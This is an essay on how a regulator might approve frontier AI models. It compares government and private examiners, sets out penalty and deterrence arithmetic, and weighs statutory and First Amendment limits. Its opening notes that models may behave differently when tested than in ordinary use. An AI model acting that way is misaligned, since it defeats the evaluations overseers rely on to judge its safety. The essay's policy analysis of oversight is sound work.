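When a company applies, the regulator has to decide how far to trust its test results. Models may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, and the company can choose which results to submit. Suppose an unsafe model has a one-in-five chance of passing an unreliable test. If the company runs the test ten times, the model has an 89 percent chance of passing at least once. The regulator should therefore make companies register important tests before running them and report every result.

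Testers who can only send questions to a model also miss a lot. Hadfield gives the example of checking whether a chatbot might encourage users to harm themselves. An outsider can send it prompts and read the answers, but can't learn how often real users write such prompts or whether a separate filter makes the answers safe. The company might also change the model after the test, or send the tester's questions to a different model from the one most customers use. Testers need usage data, records of training and filtering, and a way to confirm which model they are examining.

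Even with full access, the result may depend on who employs the testers. Three proposals divide the work between government and private organizations in different ways:

| | ARI | Hadfield | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Government | Government sets goals; private regulators turn them into technical rules | Private certifiers |
| Whether developers must take part | Yes | Yes | No |
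| Who examines the developer | Government first, perhaps joined later by private assessors | A licensed private regulator that the developer chooses | A licensed certifier that the developer chooses |
| What happens to a lax private examiner | It can lose its accreditation | It can lose its license | It can lose its license, and its clients lose their protection from lawsuits |

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes starting with government examiners, on the grounds that no independent private market for this work exists yet. Government teams would test the models, and a standing team would examine each company's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks. If enough qualified private assessors appeared, they could take over much of the work of checking whether a company follows its own safety framework. The government would always decide whether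 the framework itself is good enough.

This plan needs many more examiners than the government has. Carpenter and Ezell note that government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The federal center that tests AI models gets only about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. There are far fewer frontier developers than banks, so overseeing them wouldn't take nearly 60,000 people. But ARI itself doubts that the government could continuously examine every company and every kind of risk as the number of developers grows.

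Hadfield proposes letting private regulators compete. The government would set a goal, such as that a model must not help a terrorist group develop a biological weapon more than existing tools do. Private regulators would work out how to test for this and lose their licenses if their methods failed. Competition would give them a reason to invent better and cheaper tests, and the government would only have to judge the results. Hadfield developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

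Judging private regulators by results works well for frequent harms, such as accidents involving self-driving cars, but badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose the models that a careful regulator oversees have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the models that a careless one oversees have a 1 percent chance. After five years, the careful regulator has a 99.5 percent chance of a clean record, and the careless one has a 95 percent chance. The government could hardly tell them apart by their records, so it would have to examine their methods, which takes much of the expertise that private regulators were supposed to supply.

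Ball's plan is also limited because a developer that expects to fail can stay out. Certifiers would audit their clients once a year, and many models don't last much longer than that.

All three plans try to stop examiners from going easy on the companies they examine. Ball suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, limiting how many staff come from the industry, and barring people who recently worked in it from certifiers' boards. Under ARI's plan, developers would pay fees into a fund that the regulator runs, and the fund would pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate, and each could get only a limited share of its revenue from any one developer.

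The revenue limit would be hard to meet in such a small industry. If no developer could supply more than 25 percent of an assessor's revenue, each assessor would need at least four clients. With six developers paying equal fees and using one assessor each, only one assessor could stay within the limit. If each developer had to use two assessors, three assessors could stay within it. ARI would adjust the limit to the size of the market, but a looser limit would give less protection.

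For the most dangerous capabilities, it therefore seems better to start with government examiners and have private assessors supplement their work. The government could check the assessors by repeating some of their examinations, as ARI proposes. If it repeats a random tenth, and an assessor cuts corners on all 20 of its examinations, the government has an 88 percent chance of repeating at least one of them. If the assessor does only five examinations, the chance falls to 41 percent, so in a small industry the government would have to repeat a larger share.

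### Duties that companies leave unfinished

Once a company has approval, it has less reason to do what it promised. In the study of 2008 drug approvals that Carpenter and Ezell cite, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 follow-up commitments after five years and submitted another 8 for review. They had done neither for the remaining 51, or 60 percent. Some of those commitments may have needed more than five years, so the figures don't prove bad faith, but the companies could keep selling their drugs in the meantime.

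An AI regulator couldn't wait that long, because most models would be out of use before the five years were over. It should set deadlines in weeks or months and ask for a few important studies instead of a long list. If approval expired automatically when a study missed its deadline, the model would leave the market unless officials acted to keep it there. They might still keep extending a popular model's approval, but requiring them to publish each extension, with reasons, would make this harder to do quietly.

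A regulator may get better results by barring a developer from applying for approval of a new model until it has finished the studies it promised on the last one. The developer would then have a strong reason to finish them, and no customer would lose a model already in use. The rule would have little effect on a company that was leaving the market or whose next model was years away.

The regulator also has to detect breaches that no one has committed to report. Under ARI's plan, a safety incident or a whistleblower's complaint could lead to a special examination outside the normal schedule. Examiners would also have to report any imminent danger of severe harm that neither the federal standards nor the company's framework covered.

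### How large a penalty must be

Suppose a company would gain *G* by breaking a rule. The chance that the regulator detects the breach and punishes it is *q*, and the penalty is *F*. The company gets *G* for certain and loses *F* with probability *q*, so on average it gains *G* − *qF*. Breaking the rule stops being profitable when

*q* × *F* > *G*, or *F* > *G*/*q*

If a company would gain $500 million from a breach and the chance of detection is 25 percent, the penalty must exceed $2 billion to deter it. If the regulator takes back the $500 million, the additional fine must exceed $1.5 billion. Doubling the chance of detection to 50 percent would halve the required penalty, so spending on inspectors can partly replace very large fines.

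Existing fines are much too small for a gain of this size. The table shows the largest gain each fine could offset at a 25 percent chance of detection. The European figures come from Ayobami's percentages and assume a company with $20 billion in annual turnover.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it offsets |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $250,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | $3 million for later violations | $750,000 |
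| EU AI Act, most violations | 3% of turnover: $600 million | $150 million |
| EU AI Act, prohibited uses of AI | 7% of turnover: $1.4 billion | $350 million |

The state fines would be too small even if the regulator caught every breach. The 3 percent European fine would be enough if the regulator caught 84 percent of breaches, or if the company's turnover were above about $67 billion.

The formula assumes that the company can pay and that its managers care only about its average profit. A startup with $300 million can't pay a $2 billion fine, so the threat of one deters it no more than a $300 million fine would. But managers may fear scandal or prison more than a fine on the company. Ayobami would refer the worst cases, such as falsified test results that lead to substantial harm, for criminal prosecution.

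Heavy penalties can also discourage companies from reporting their own breaches. Suppose a company has gained $500 million from a breach and faces a $2 billion penalty with a 25 percent chance of detection. Staying silent costs it $500 million on average, so it will confess only if the penalty for confessing is lower. But a lower penalty would let the company profit by breaking the rule and then confessing. Raising the full penalty to $3 billion solves the problem, because silence then costs $750 million on average. A $600 million penalty for companies that confess would then exceed the gain from the breach but still cost less than staying silent.

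Accidental breaches need gentler treatment, because the company didn't plan to profit from them. ARI would protect companies that correct errors in their reports in good faith, and would never punish a company merely for disclosing something truthfully.

### Whether a regulator would withdraw a popular model

Withdrawing approval can cost a company more than most fines, but the loss takes time to add up. If a model earns $1 billion a year, a six-month suspension costs $500 million. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the regulator would have to suspend the model for two years to offset a $500 million gain from a breach, and by then the model would probably be obsolete. Suspending all of a company's models, or refusing to consider its next one, would be a much stronger threat.

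Deterrence also depends on whether the company believes the regulator will withdraw approval. Suppose the regulator detects 25 percent of breaches but would withdraw approval in only one in five of those cases. The chance of punishment is then 5 percent, and the loss from withdrawal would have to exceed $10 billion to deter the same breach.

The suspension of Fable 5 showed that the US government will take a leading model off the market, but the model had been out for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. A model that hospitals and software companies had used for a year would be much harder to withdraw, and its developer would know this. The regulator therefore has the most power just after release and should do its most thorough checks then.

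The regulator needs milder penalties that it would be willing to use. Ayobami suggests fines for minor breaches, such as late reports, and suspension of particular activities for serious ones, such as skipping required outside tests. A company would lose its license for deliberately hiding risks or defying an order to stop. The regulator could also bar a company from taking new customers, or make it go back to the last approved version of its model. Companies would have to keep that version ready to run, but customers could keep working while the company fixed the new one.

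Dangerous models need a faster procedure. Under ARI's plan, a senior official could order a company to immediately stop using a model or recall it from service. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The official could use this power against even the most popular model. It would be unsuitable for punishing a late report or an unfinished study, because neither proves that severe harm is close.

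Private certification doesn't avoid the problem of models that are too popular to withdraw. Under Ball's plan, revoking a lax certifier's license would remove legal protection from every company it had certified. This gives developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers, and Ball expects the government to use the power only for serious misconduct. But if one certifier covered three of the six largest developers, revoking its license over one of them would also punish the other two, which might have done nothing wrong. Officials might therefore hesitate, and developers might feel safer if they all chose the same certifier.

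### The need for a statute

American states can set their own penalties, as California and New York have, but a federal agency can impose penalties only if Congress has authorized them. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the June 2026 executive order couldn't lawfully have created a mandatory permit system because it invoked no statute authorizing one. The essay predicts that courts would immediately block a permit system without a plausible legal basis, and that even a Supreme Court majority friendly to President Trump wouldn't rush to approve it.

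The government could try to rely on an older law, as it apparently did with export controls against Anthropic. But Mark and Scher expect approval regulation to need new legislation, partly because of the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorize an agency's power over matters of great economic or political importance. A court might uphold an export order against one model but reject a permanent licensing system based on the same law.

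Even with a new statute, the agency could be too slow. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary federal rulemaking may not keep up with AI. Congress could put the main risks, the penalties and the right of appeal into the law, and let the agency revise the technical standards. Under ARI's similar plan, the statute would list five areas of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and the regulator could add to the list but not shorten it. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

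### The free-speech objection

American courts could still strike down parts of such a law under the First Amendment, because they are very suspicious of prior restraints on speech. When the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, it lost because it couldn't show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage." If courts applied this test to AI models, a regulator would rarely have such proof before a release and would lose most of its cases.

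Mark and Scher, who consider approval regulation sound policy, offer several replies, including that a model's weights probably aren't speech. In the 1990s a researcher, Bernstein, challenged a rule requiring a license to export his encryption program. The courts were willing to protect source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to each other, but the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, which only instructs a machine. Weights are more like object code, since nobody discusses a model's trillions of numbers one by one. But the case isn't binding, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher also think that training algorithms and the text people produce with models probably are protected.

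They also argue that approval regulation is closer to a permit system than to censorship. Courts accept permit systems that affect speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, a court can review them, and the government must justify a refusal. Courts apply a less strict test to rules that don't depend on the content of speech. They have upheld several restrictions on software because of what the software did, including a requirement that sellers of an automated trading program register with a federal agency.

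Many safety tests concern content. A language model acts mainly by producing text, so a test of whether it helps with biological weapons has to examine what that text contains. Safety training can also accidentally change a model's political leanings, so critics could say that a required test indirectly censors opinions. If a court agreed that a condition was about content, the government would have to show that the condition served a compelling interest and restricted little more speech than necessary.

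Mark and Scher think that some conditions could pass even this test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations, without proof that those organizations were about to attack the United States. A limit on help with biological weapons has a similar purpose. Mark and Scher are less sure about conditions meant to prevent loss of control, a risk that some judges may find too abstract. A condition on how a company protects its weights should be easier to defend than either of these, because it regulates security rather than what anyone says.

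The burden of proof could cause more trouble. Most approval plans make the developer show that its model is safe, but a permit system for speech makes the government justify each refusal. Congress could reconcile the two by setting pass-or-fail conditions, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers on a specified test. The government would then have to prove only that the model had failed the test, not that it would cause a catastrophe. It would be much harder to defend a refusal based on a general judgment that the developer hadn't shown its model to be safe.
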